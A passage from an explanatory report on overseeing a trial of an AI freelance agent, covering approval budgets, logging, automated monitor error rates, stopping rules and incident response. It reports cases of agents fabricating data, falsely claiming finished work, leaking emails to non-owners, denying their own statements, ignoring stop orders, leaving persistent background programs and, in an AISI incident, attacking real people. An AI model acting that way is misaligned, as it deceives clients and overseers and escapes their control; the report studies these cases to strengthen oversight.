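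Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with, or people may think harder about a whole piece of work than about one small step. The second explanation would support one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest, which is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then review it all at once. For a freelance agent, the reviewer could read the whole conversation with a client together with the next draft.

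Their other remedies fall into three groups. Some make reviewers think before approving, for instance by having them record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Others measure attention. The operator can track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The last group changes working conditions by giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, having them regularly practice doing the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

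Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring attention has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows that reviews are timed can simply wait before clicking. Planted errors are harder to game, and they measure what the operator wants to know, which is whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested the remedies together, and a few are their own new proposals.

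Critics might answer that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. Bengio and colleagues mention an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users seem to have changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising.

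A second objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations of an agent's reasoning, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. People also still need breaks after hours of approvals, however good the tools are.

The most serious problem with reviewer fatigue is its effect on graduated autonomy. An operator who relaxes the rules because a reviewer approved 200 messages in a row may be mistaking the reviewer's tiredness for evidence that the agent is reliable. Fewer approvals would also leave the reviewer less familiar with the agent's work when a hard case arrives. Graduated autonomy can still be a good idea, but the decision to relax approval needs separate evidence. For example, a second person could reread a sample of approved messages without knowing what the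 first reviewer decided.

### Limits and approval in the example trial

The operator of the example trial puts $500 in the agent's account for platform fees and software, and allows at most five open jobs at a time. At $120 each, five jobs put $600 of the clients' money at stake, which brings the total at stake to at most $1,100 at once. If the agent could take on all 60 jobs together, the total would be $7,700.

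The $500 limit holds only if the agent can't spend what it earns. The agent finishes three jobs on an average day and earns $360. If that money stayed in its account, the balance could reach $7,700 by the end of the trial. The platform should therefore pay the earnings into an account that only the operator controls.

The limit on open jobs also restricts how much work the agent can do. To finish three jobs a day with only five open at a time, it has to close each one in about 1.7 working days on average, including the time the client takes to accept the work. If jobs took three working days, the agent could complete only about 33 in four weeks. The operator would have to accept the smaller trial or raise the limit, which would put more of the clients' money at risk.

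The remaining limits could look like this:

| Limit | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One account on the platform, no email | The harness, which blocks all other websites |
| Contacts | Clients with an open job, and clients who have hired the agent | The harness |
| Messages | 25 proposals and 40 client messages a day, 400 and 600 in total | The harness |
| Client data | One workspace and memory per job | The harness |
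| Working hours | 9 am to 5 pm on working days | The harness, which holds messages overnight |

The $1,100 doesn't include harm that has no price on the platform. A client could lose far more than $120 if their confidential spreadsheet leaks, and can't recover the lost time if poor work makes them miss a deadline. Approval is meant to prevent some of these harms.

If a person spends three minutes on each of the 940 outward actions, approving them all takes 47 hours, or 2 hours 21 minutes per working day. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, this costs $1,410, about a fifth of what the clients pay. Approving only the 400 proposals and 60 deliveries takes 23 hours.

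That saves 24 hours but leaves all 480 client messages unchecked. In these messages the agent answers questions, promises deadlines, discusses the client's files and responds to criticism. The operator would spend 20 of the 23 hours on proposals, which are one of the less sensitive actions because a client can still ignore or question a proposal before hiring. This would also repeat the AI Village's exemption for replies.

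A better plan is to approve everything in the first week, then a selection. The first week has 100 proposals, 120 messages and 15 deliveries, which take 11 hours 45 minutes to approve. The operator's planned review of the first 100 proposals falls at the end of that week. Over the next three weeks, a person approves all 45 deliveries, a random fifth of the 300 proposals, and two of the eight messages for each job. The harness selects messages that have an attachment, change a price or deadline, or answer a complaint, and fills any remaining places at random. If more than two messages in a job meet these conditions, the person reads them all. At two messages per job, approvals over these three weeks take another 9 hours 45 minutes.

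| What a person approves | Actions | Time | What goes out unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 940 | 47 hours | Nothing |
| Proposals and deliveries | 460 | 23 hours | 480 client messages |
| Everything in week one, then a selection | 430 | 21.5 hours | 240 proposals and 270 client messages |

Three minutes is probably too short to review a delivery, since the evaluators in the offline replay spent ten. Allowing ten minutes would add seven hours to every row of the table.

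The operator should move to reviewing only a selection of messages if the first week goes well, and even a week without false claims is limited evidence. If none of 120 messages contains a false claim, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 2.5% on the share of messages that do. But those messages go to only about 15 clients, so an agent that repeats false claims to the same client could still deceive up to one client in five.

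How carefully a reviewer reads matters at least as much as how many hours they spend. After the closed trial, about nine of the 480 messages could still be false. A reviewer who read all 480 would stop only about one of the nine at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, compared with about seven at an 80% rate. Someone who spends three minutes on each message would probably do better than testers clicking through requests, but the operator shouldn't assume so.

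The operator can test whether the reviewer catches errors by planting some in the agent's messages. One a day makes 20 over the trial and takes the reviewer an extra hour. The harness has to block the messages with planted errors even if the reviewer approves them, or the test would deceive a client. If the reviewer catches all 20, the rule of three suggests that they miss at most 15% of errors of that kind. If they miss several in the first week, the operator should split the work into shorter sessions or bring in a second reviewer before letting any messages go out unchecked.

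## Watching the agent while it runs

In the example trial, the agent takes 510 of its 940 outward actions without approval, and a tired reviewer may miss errors in the other 430. The operator therefore needs a way to notice problems during the trial, starting with a complete log.

### What to record

For every action that reaches another person, the log should contain the exact text or file, the recipient, the time and the job it belonged to. The harness should also store each tool call with its result, each payment, the agent's stated reasoning, and any replies. Replies are easy to leave out because the agent didn't write them, but someone who read only the AI Village's emails to charities couldn't have known that Heifer International had turned the tool down. The log should also include the model version and the prompt, since a change to either can make last week's results a poor guide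 to this week's.

The harness should write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it. The agent's own memory is no substitute. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how the AI Village's agents summarise their memory when it gets too long. The summaries keep conclusions without the doubts about them, so an agent may later read "I verified before reporting" and treat the matter as settled.

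Other agents are not reliable judges of the record either. In one AI Village game, some agents secretly played saboteurs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was one of them. It then denied having said this, even after another agent produced the timestamped messages. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information. A person with access to the log could have settled the dispute quickly.

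The operator can use a log to verify what the agent did, but not whether what it wrote was true. Kozobarich mentions agents that spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents pointed to their logs, which showed only that they had searched. The operator should therefore also collect outside records, such as the platform's payment history and bank statements.

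A complete log conflicts with the rule that the harness deletes each client's files after the job. One compromise is to keep the messages, the file names and a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if the file changes) of each delivered file. The operator limits who can read the log and deletes it on a date given in the consent form. Anyone auditing a delivery then has to do so before the harness deletes the files.

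### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents sometimes report finishing work they haven't finished, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues found in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The team ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and an owner who set it up and controlled it. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

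One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup instead, which cut off its access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

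Other reports were incomplete rather than false. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, Ash started two background programs with no way to end and declared "Setup Complete!" Someone asked an agent called Jarvis for every email from a 12-hour period, and it listed six. When they asked it to check, it found 18.

The study doesn't show how often this happens, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, not estimating rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting outsiders talk to an agent directly. But *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found similar behaviour in all 11 agents it tested. The researchers broke the agents' tools or asked for files that weren't available. The agents frequently guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning what they had done, and several models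 fabricated a file.

A freelance agent could do the same when a client's spreadsheet fails to open, and the client might receive a tidy analysis of invented numbers. Zhu and Cai argue that operators should verify success with outside evidence rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. If the agent reports a refund, the operator checks the platform's payment record. If it reports a finished analysis, someone opens the file and compares a few figures with the client's data.

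### Whose instructions the agent followed

Shapira and colleagues also tested whom the agents obeyed. The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked openly suspicious. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Ash then gave him the full text of nine emails unrelated to him. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything, including the number.

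On a freelance platform, the operator can't tell the agent to obey only its owner, because clients are supposed to give it instructions too. A client may ask for a different colour in a logo, but not for a list of the agent's other jobs. The log should therefore record who asked for each action, and the reviewer should check whether that person had the right to ask for it.

### What the agent's reasoning can reveal

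The AI Village publishes its agents' reasoning, so it is a good test of how much an operator can learn from reading it. In a post about the agents' emails, Tekofsky reported that the staff had noticed no cases of an agent stating an intent to lie and then lying. The later review of 109,000 reasoning summaries found 64 such cases, or about one in every 1,700 summaries. Tekofsky reports that these agents gave fake web addresses or claimed actions they had never taken. Some of the cases may be more recent than the first post, but the difference suggests that people who read reasoning casually can miss even explicit statements of an intent to lie.

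Most of the false claims in the emails came with no such statement. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up usage figures for the puzzle game, it wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning. An honest marketing assistant might have written the same note before looking up the real figures.

When OpenAI's o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it created plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. Only its reasoning from when it created them showed that they were fake, so an operator who keeps just the latest memory would find a false figure recorded as fact.

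A stated intent to fabricate is a good reason to check an action immediately, but its absence is almost no evidence that the action is honest. A program can search the reasoning for words such as "placeholder", "synthetic" and "simulate". To catch fabrications the agent doesn't state, the reviewer has to look in the log for the source of each factual claim in a message. If a proposal mentions five years of experience and nothing in the log supports that, the claim is a problem regardless of the agent's reasoning.

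### Five ways to watch

The table compares five ways of watching the agent in the example trial. It uses assumed times of one minute per outward action for reviewing a day's log, ten minutes for a thorough audit, and five minutes for checking an alarm. The auditor picks five actions a day at random.

| Method | How soon it finds a fault | Operator's time over four weeks | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
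| Live watching | Within minutes | 160 hours | Errors that look normal, especially late in the day |
| Daily log review | Within a day | About 16 hours | False claims that the log can't disprove |
| Random audits | Days or weeks for a rare fault | About 17 hours | Anything outside the sample |
| Automated monitor | Within seconds | About 5 hours, plus setup | Errors it doesn't recognise, every time they occur |
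| Complaints | Days, weeks or never | Little | Harm that people don't notice or don't report |

Watching live is practical for one agent over a few hours, but not for the AI Village, where Kozobarich reports 27 agents running for eight hours a day. It can also mislead the observer. The owner of Flux, another agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked, and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages, which the full log would have shown.

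Complaints take the operator little effort because outside parties do the work, which is a good reason not to rely on them. They can still reveal problems that every other method misses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page for its online shop, but a fan wrote in to point out that it had done neither. A person should read the complaints rather than leave them to the agent, since ColonistOne answered one by criticising the professor who made it.

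These methods complement one another, so a small trial should combine an automated monitor with random audits and a complaints address. A daily log review is worth adding in the first week, when the operator knows least about how the agent behaves.

### How often automated monitors are wrong

A monitor can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Anthropic has published how often each error occurs in auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code that did much better than human testers at stopping dangerous commands. Auto mode first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding.

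Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full check flagged 0.4%. But the full check also missed more of the 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far: 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With only 52 cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

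The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse could lead to a bad decision. The monitor did worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. With only the agent's actions, it had the fewest misses but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests monitors on this problem with 40 scenarios, each pairing one action with four different sets of permissions. A monitor for a freelance agent therefore needs the agent's scope and the client's instructions for the job,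 as well as the message it is checking.

A monitor's miss rate depends heavily on the cases it reviews, and borderline cases can be much harder than everyday ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's permission. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate.

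An operator who can't use a finished product can ask a general-purpose model to review the agent's work, but the model may miss many failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role. The model caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, while the researchers' analysis had assumed 90% and 2%.

Other general models raise far more false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised one on 43% of safe runs and GPT-4.1 on 86%, compared with 2.4% for a small model that the researchers trained for the purpose. Some of these general models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the operator should still measure the error rates.

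For a narrow task, a simpler program can be a better choice than an AI judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for false successes, where an agent claims to have finished a task it failed. A statistical detector that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of the false successes, while the strongest AI judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were wrong. If the same rates held for the example trial, checking the six flagged jobs out of 60 would uncover about three false successes and miss one, which seems well worth an hour of a reviewer's time.

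The operator can usually choose how sensitive a monitor is. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that detects when coding agents are stuck in loops. At its least sensitive setting, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11% of failures. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 85%, but about one alarm in seven was false. The less sensitive setting is better for interrupting the agent automatically, and the more sensitive one for alerting a person.

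### Alarms in the example trial

Suppose 2% of the agent's 940 outward actions, or about 19, are harmful. The operator's monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 921 harmless actions. It therefore raises about 63 alarms, of which 17 are real and 46 are false, and misses two harmful actions. Nearly three out of four alarms are false because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

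The table shows what would happen at the published error rates. These rates come from monitors that check coding and other tool use, so they are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would judge messages to clients.

| Monitor | Harmful actions it catches | Harmless actions it flags | Alarms | Real alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed for the example | 90% | 5% | 63 | 17 | 2 |
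| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 96 | 18 | 1 |
| Auto mode's full check | 83% | 0.4% | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 54.8% | 5.2% | 58 | 10 | 9 |

The operator of the Gemini monitor would be in the worst position, because the monitor would miss almost half of the harmful actions while raising nearly as many alarms as in the assumed case. Getting about three alarms a day might lead the operator to think the monitor was working well.

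When harmful actions are rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only 0.5% of the actions were harmful, the assumed monitor would raise about 51 alarms, and only one in 12 would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed 11 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

Even without that fatigue, people often misjudge the cases they review. In the randomised study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to decide case by case approved 40% of the requests from an agent that was going beyond its task. If the operator's reviewer dismissed 40% of the 17 real alarms, about seven harmful actions would get through in addition to the two that the monitor missed, for a total of about nine.

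The operator should measure the monitor's error rates before the live trial. The closed trial produces 160 messages, and at a rate of 2% about three of them would be harmful. That is too few to estimate the catch rate, so the operator has to plant more errors. Even if the monitor catches 18 out of 20 errors, its true catch rate could be from about 70% to 97%.

The planted errors used for this test shouldn't be the ones the operator used to adjust the monitor. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise decide how much human review an agent needs by choosing the review rules on one set of cases, freezing them, and testing them on another. Their results also show that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to how much review it needs, because that also depends on how easy its errors are to pick out. Two agents that audited medical records were right in 72.8% and 72.5%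 of cases, but to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and only 29.6% of the second's.

### How far a fault can spread

If a person reviews the log at the end of each day, a fault that starts in the morning can affect 47 actions before anyone sees it. A fault that starts at a random moment affects about 24 on average. With a weekly review, the maximum rises to 235.

A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would usually flag a repeated fault the first or second time, if each repetition gave it an independent chance of catching the fault. But if an agent tells every client it has a certificate it doesn't have, a monitor without a list of the agent's real qualifications will probably miss the false claim every time. A random audit could find the error on the first day, because the auditor would look for the certificate.

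Random audits take longer to catch a rare fault. If one action in 20 is faulty and the auditor checks five a day, they have a 23% chance of finding a faulty one on any given day. Finding the first would take more than four days on average, by which time the agent would have taken about 200 actions, ten of them faulty.

### What a clean audit proves

Faults may exist even when none are found, and the rule of three, which earlier sections used to set upper limits, shows how common they could be. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that n independent deliveries are all faultless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n when p is small.

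In the example trial, 60 faultless deliveries put an upper limit of about 5% on the true fault rate, just as the 60 replayed jobs did. A single fault among them would raise the limit to nearly 8%. Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes about 300 faultless deliveries. At the same pace, the agent would need 20 weeks to make them, and an auditor who spent ten minutes on each would need 50 hours.

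These limits assume that the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor notices only 80%, 60 audits provide about as much evidence as 48 perfect ones, and the upper limit rises to just over 6%. The operator can estimate this rate by planting errors, as with the reviewer who approves messages. The limits also apply only to the agent that the auditor checked, so if the operator changes the model during the experiment, the count restarts.

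## Deciding when to stop, and who decides

A log or an alarm protects people only if someone acts on it. Before the trial starts, the operator should write down which findings will pause the trial and which will end it.

Operators become worse judges of when to stop once the agent is running. By then they have spent money and want a result, and most early warnings could have an innocent explanation, such as an unusually difficult client or an agent that is still settling in. The operators of MJ Rathbun and ColonistOne both let their agents continue despite signs of trouble. An operator who ignores a written stopping rule at least has to explain why, even though the rule can't force them to stop.

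### The clinical-trial model

In 1967, advisers to the US National Heart Institute recommended that a formal committee review the results of a medical trial as they came in. They recognised that people closely involved in running a trial can't be fully objective about signs of trouble. Researchers now call such a committee a data and safety monitoring board, or a data monitoring committee. Draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), describes how one works.

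The company or institution that sponsors the trial usually appoints the board. Its members are mostly doctors from the relevant specialties and people with clinical trial experience, and they should include a statistician. The sponsor can pay them, but they should have no other financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment.

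A written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient joins, sets out when the board will meet, what data it will see and what it can recommend. At each interim review, an independent statistician shows the board how patients on the new treatment are doing compared with the others. The sponsor doesn't see this comparison, because seeing it could influence how they run the rest of the trial. The board then recommends continuing, changing, suspending or ending the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but must investigate the board's safety findings and may have to report them to the FDA.

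The more often a board looks at the data, the more likely it is to see a striking result by chance. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin in batches of ten will eventually get a batch with eight heads, which wouldn't show that the coin is biased. A board that looks several times therefore needs a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall risk of a false conclusion low. The FDA still considers it reasonable to require less proof to stop a trial because of harm than to stop it because the treatment works.

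### What carries over to agents

Independence, a written charter and the lower standard of proof for harm are just as useful in a trial of an agent. US rules require a monitoring board only for emergency research on patients who haven't all given informed consent. Agents also affect people who never agreed to take part, so there is a good case for independent oversight of agent trials.

Other parts of the model fit less well. Doctors know who their patients are and can follow up with them, but an operator may know the person an agent harms only as a name in a client's spreadsheet. Medical boards can also count similar events, such as heart attacks. An operator can't sensibly total harms as different as a late logo and a leaked bank statement, so each kind of harm needs its own rule.

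Most agent trials have no comparison group. If three of the 60 jobs in the example trial go wrong, the operator can't tell from the trial alone whether a human freelancer would have done better. But the cause of a harm is often easier to establish than in a medical trial. A patient who has a heart attack might have had it without the treatment, whereas the operator can check the log to see whether the agent sent a false message.

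The biggest difference is speed, because the agent can take 235 outward actions between two weekly meetings. The FDA doubts that a board is practical for short trials. Where oversight is critical, it suggests using an independent monitor or pausing before each increase in dose. Both ideas suit a four-week trial. One independent person can replace the board, and the operator can pause before loosening any control, for example before going from approving every message to approving a selection.

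### Events that stop a trial at once

Some events should stop the trial the first time they happen, either because they cause severe harm that is hard to undo or because they show that a safeguard has failed.

| Event in the example trial | Why one case is enough |
|---|---|
| The agent deals with a minor | The operator's consent process assumes adults |
| The agent makes a payment outside its scope | The spending controls have failed |
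| The agent tries to reach systems outside the test | It may find a route that nobody has blocked |
| A client's file reaches someone else | Nobody can undo the leak |
| The log fails, or nobody is on duty | Nobody would notice the other events |

The size of the payment doesn't matter, because an agent that can spend $5 outside its scope can probably spend $500. Attempts to reach other systems are harder to judge. Agents often run into blocks by accident, for example by following a link in a client's brief, and an operator who stopped the trial each time would learn very little. The rule should apply when the agent tries to get around a block, for instance by searching for a password. The operator can count the accidents and investigate them if they become frequent.

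When the monitor raises an alarm, the harness should hold all outgoing actions until a person has checked the alarm. The trial stops only if the person confirms the event. Most of the monitor's alarms in the example trial are false, so if every alarm ended the trial, it would end soon after it started.

### The UK institute's runs in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to stop a set of tests in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure their full ability, it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

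In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

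No monitor was checking the agents for this kind of behaviour as they ran. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, stopped all related tests and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. A rule that stops a trial at the first contact with an outsider is useful only if a person or program is checking for that contact.

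Stopping every run made sense because one agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An operator running several copies of an agent should likewise pause all of them until it is clear that the fault affects only one.

The 8% figure also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with other models. An operator who tests several models therefore needs to count harms separately for each one.

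AISI gives several reasons for what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents with correct instructions also went too far. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It still can't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

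Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI replies in effect that evaluators commonly use such settings to find out what a model can do. But it also says the agents needed the internet to download tools. A list of approved download sites would probably have been enough for that, so Willison's criticism seems fair.

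AISI is adding network controls to these tests and requires staff to justify any internet access. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but METR had not listed one among its publications by late November 2026.

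### Rates that stop a trial as harms accumulate

The operator of the example trial expected about one job in 20 to go wrong, so a single late delivery is no reason to end the trial. Deciding when to stop means deciding how many bad jobs are too many.

Suppose a trial stops if three of its first 20 jobs harm the client. If each job independently has the same chance p of harming the client, the chance that exactly k of the 20 do is C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k jobs from 20. The chance that the trial continues is the sum of these probabilities for k = 0, 1 and 2. The table compares this rule with one that stops the trial at four harmful jobs.

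| True share of jobs that harm the client | Chance of stopping at three | Chance of stopping at four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 13% |
| 20% | 79% | 59% |

With a threshold of three, an agent that performs as expected has an 8% chance of being stopped by bad luck. Raising the threshold to four cuts that risk to 2%, but an agent that harms one client in five then has a 41% chance of getting through the first 20 jobs without being stopped.

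Without a stopping rule, that worse agent would harm 12 of the 60 clients on average. If the operator stops as soon as the threshold is reached, a threshold of three reduces the average to about four clients, and a threshold of four reduces it to between six and seven. Jobs still open when the operator stops could add about one more.

Three is the better threshold if reaching it only pauses the trial. A one-day pause delays three jobs worth $360, and sparing about two clients justifies that small delay. If the rule ended the trial for good, the operator would have more reason to choose four, because a false alarm would mean losing all the evidence from the remaining jobs.

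The same limit becomes too strict if the operator applies it to every batch. The trial has three batches of 20 jobs, and using a limit of three in each raises the chance of stopping an agent with a 5% rate from 8% to 21%. A limit of four in every batch lowers that chance to about 5% and still stops an agent with a 20% rate 93% of the time, though often later. A reasonable compromise is to use three for the first batch, when the operator knows least about the agent, and four for the other two. This stops the better agent about 10% of the time and the worse one about 97% of the time.

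A limit also needs to cover a fixed number of jobs. Without one, the rule "stop after three harmed clients" would halt the better agent 58% of the time over 60 jobs, because the operator expected three bad jobs from that agent anyway.

These calculations assume that the operator notices every harm. If the operator notices only 80%, the chance of stopping the worse agent in the first batch falls from 79% to 64%. The calculations also assume that harms are independent, but one bad line in the prompt could spoil several jobs in a row. In that case, three harms are weaker evidence that the agent is generally unreliable, but pausing is still right because the operator can find the line and fix it.

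The operator must also define harm in advance. Otherwise, when a third complaint arrives, the operator may be tempted to decide that the second one didn't count. The definition could cover work that the client reasonably rejects, a missed deadline, or a false claim that the client relied on. In some medical trials, a separate committee decides whether an event meets the definition without knowing which treatment the patient received. Similarly, the person who decides whether a job caused harm shouldn't know how close the experiment is to its limit.

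### A stop control outside the conversation

A stopping rule is useless if the agent keeps going after being told to stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue sent her OpenClaw agent messages ordering it to stop deleting her email, but it continued, and she ran to her computer, as Krebs on Security (2026) recounts. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

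Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suspected her real inbox was too large for the agent. The inbox's size may explain why the agent lost her instruction to ask first, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. The AI Accelerator Institute says those messages waited in a queue behind the agent's current task. This explanation is second-hand, but it fits how many harnesses work.

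A model receives an order to stop as text in its prompt. The harness may deliver the order too late, and the model may carry on after receiving it. The stop control should therefore act on the harness and the accounts, not on the model. When someone uses it, the harness stops carrying out actions and discards unsent messages, and the operator withdraws the agent's access to the platform. The operator must also end any programs the agent has started, since they can keep running without the model, like the two that Ash left in the background. AISI ended the runs and also isolated the machines involved.

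The responsible person and the deputy should both be able to use the stop control from a phone. They should test it before the trial by stopping the agent in the middle of a task and counting how many actions still get through. The agent in the example trial takes an outward action about every ten minutes, so if stopping it took an hour, about six more actions could reach clients.

Stopping an experiment can harm clients who are waiting for work. The example trial has at most five open jobs, so the operator needs either a person who can finish them or up to $600 for refunds.

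### Who decides

Anyone on the operator's team should be able to pause the trial, but the operator shouldn't be able to restart it alone. This is stricter than the practice in medical trials, where the sponsor has the final say. A sponsor that dismisses its monitoring board's safety findings may have to answer to the FDA, but an agent's operator often answers to no regulator. EU law does require companies to suspend some tests after a serious incident.

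There are good reasons to let the operator explain an incident and propose a fix. The operator knows the agent best and is responsible if something goes wrong, while an outsider may be too cautious because they gain nothing from the trial's success. These reasons are weaker support for letting the operator judge whether the fix is good enough, since the operator wants to continue.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but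 not to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will spend four months inside the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are brief, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

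Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research discovered several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. But the companies choose their evaluators, and the agreements mainly cover what those evaluators can see and publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators who can only publish a report afterwards also can't protect a client while an agent is deceiving them.

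The independent person in the example trial therefore needs the power to pause the trial, as well as full access to the log. The operator pays them the same fee however long the trial lasts, and lets them tell the platform and the clients about anything the operator withheld. They review the log at the end of each week and after every pause, and are available by phone while the agent is working. After a pause, the operator identifies the cause, fixes it and repeats the relevant part of the closed trial. The agent resumes work only when the independent person agrees in writing. If nobody can find the cause within a week, the trial ends.

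## Telling people, repairing harm and assigning responsibility

Pausing an agent protects only the people it hasn't reached yet. Those it has already harmed need an explanation from the operator, and some need their money back. Waiting until after the harm to plan this response will delay it, so most of the preparation belongs before the trial.

### Eight steps after a harm

| Step | What the operator does | What has to be ready beforehand |
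|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the agent and holds its unsent messages | A tested stop control and someone on duty |
| Preserve | Copies the log, the agent's memory and the files for the job | A way to suspend automatic deletion |
| Find | Searches for everyone the same fault affected | A log that people can search by recipient, file and claim |
| Tell | Explains what happened and names the person responsible | A contact address in every message, and a way to reach each client |
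| Correct | Sends the true version to everyone who got the false one | A person with the authority to write corrections |
| Repay | Refunds the fee and pays for other losses | Money set aside, and someone who can spend it at once |
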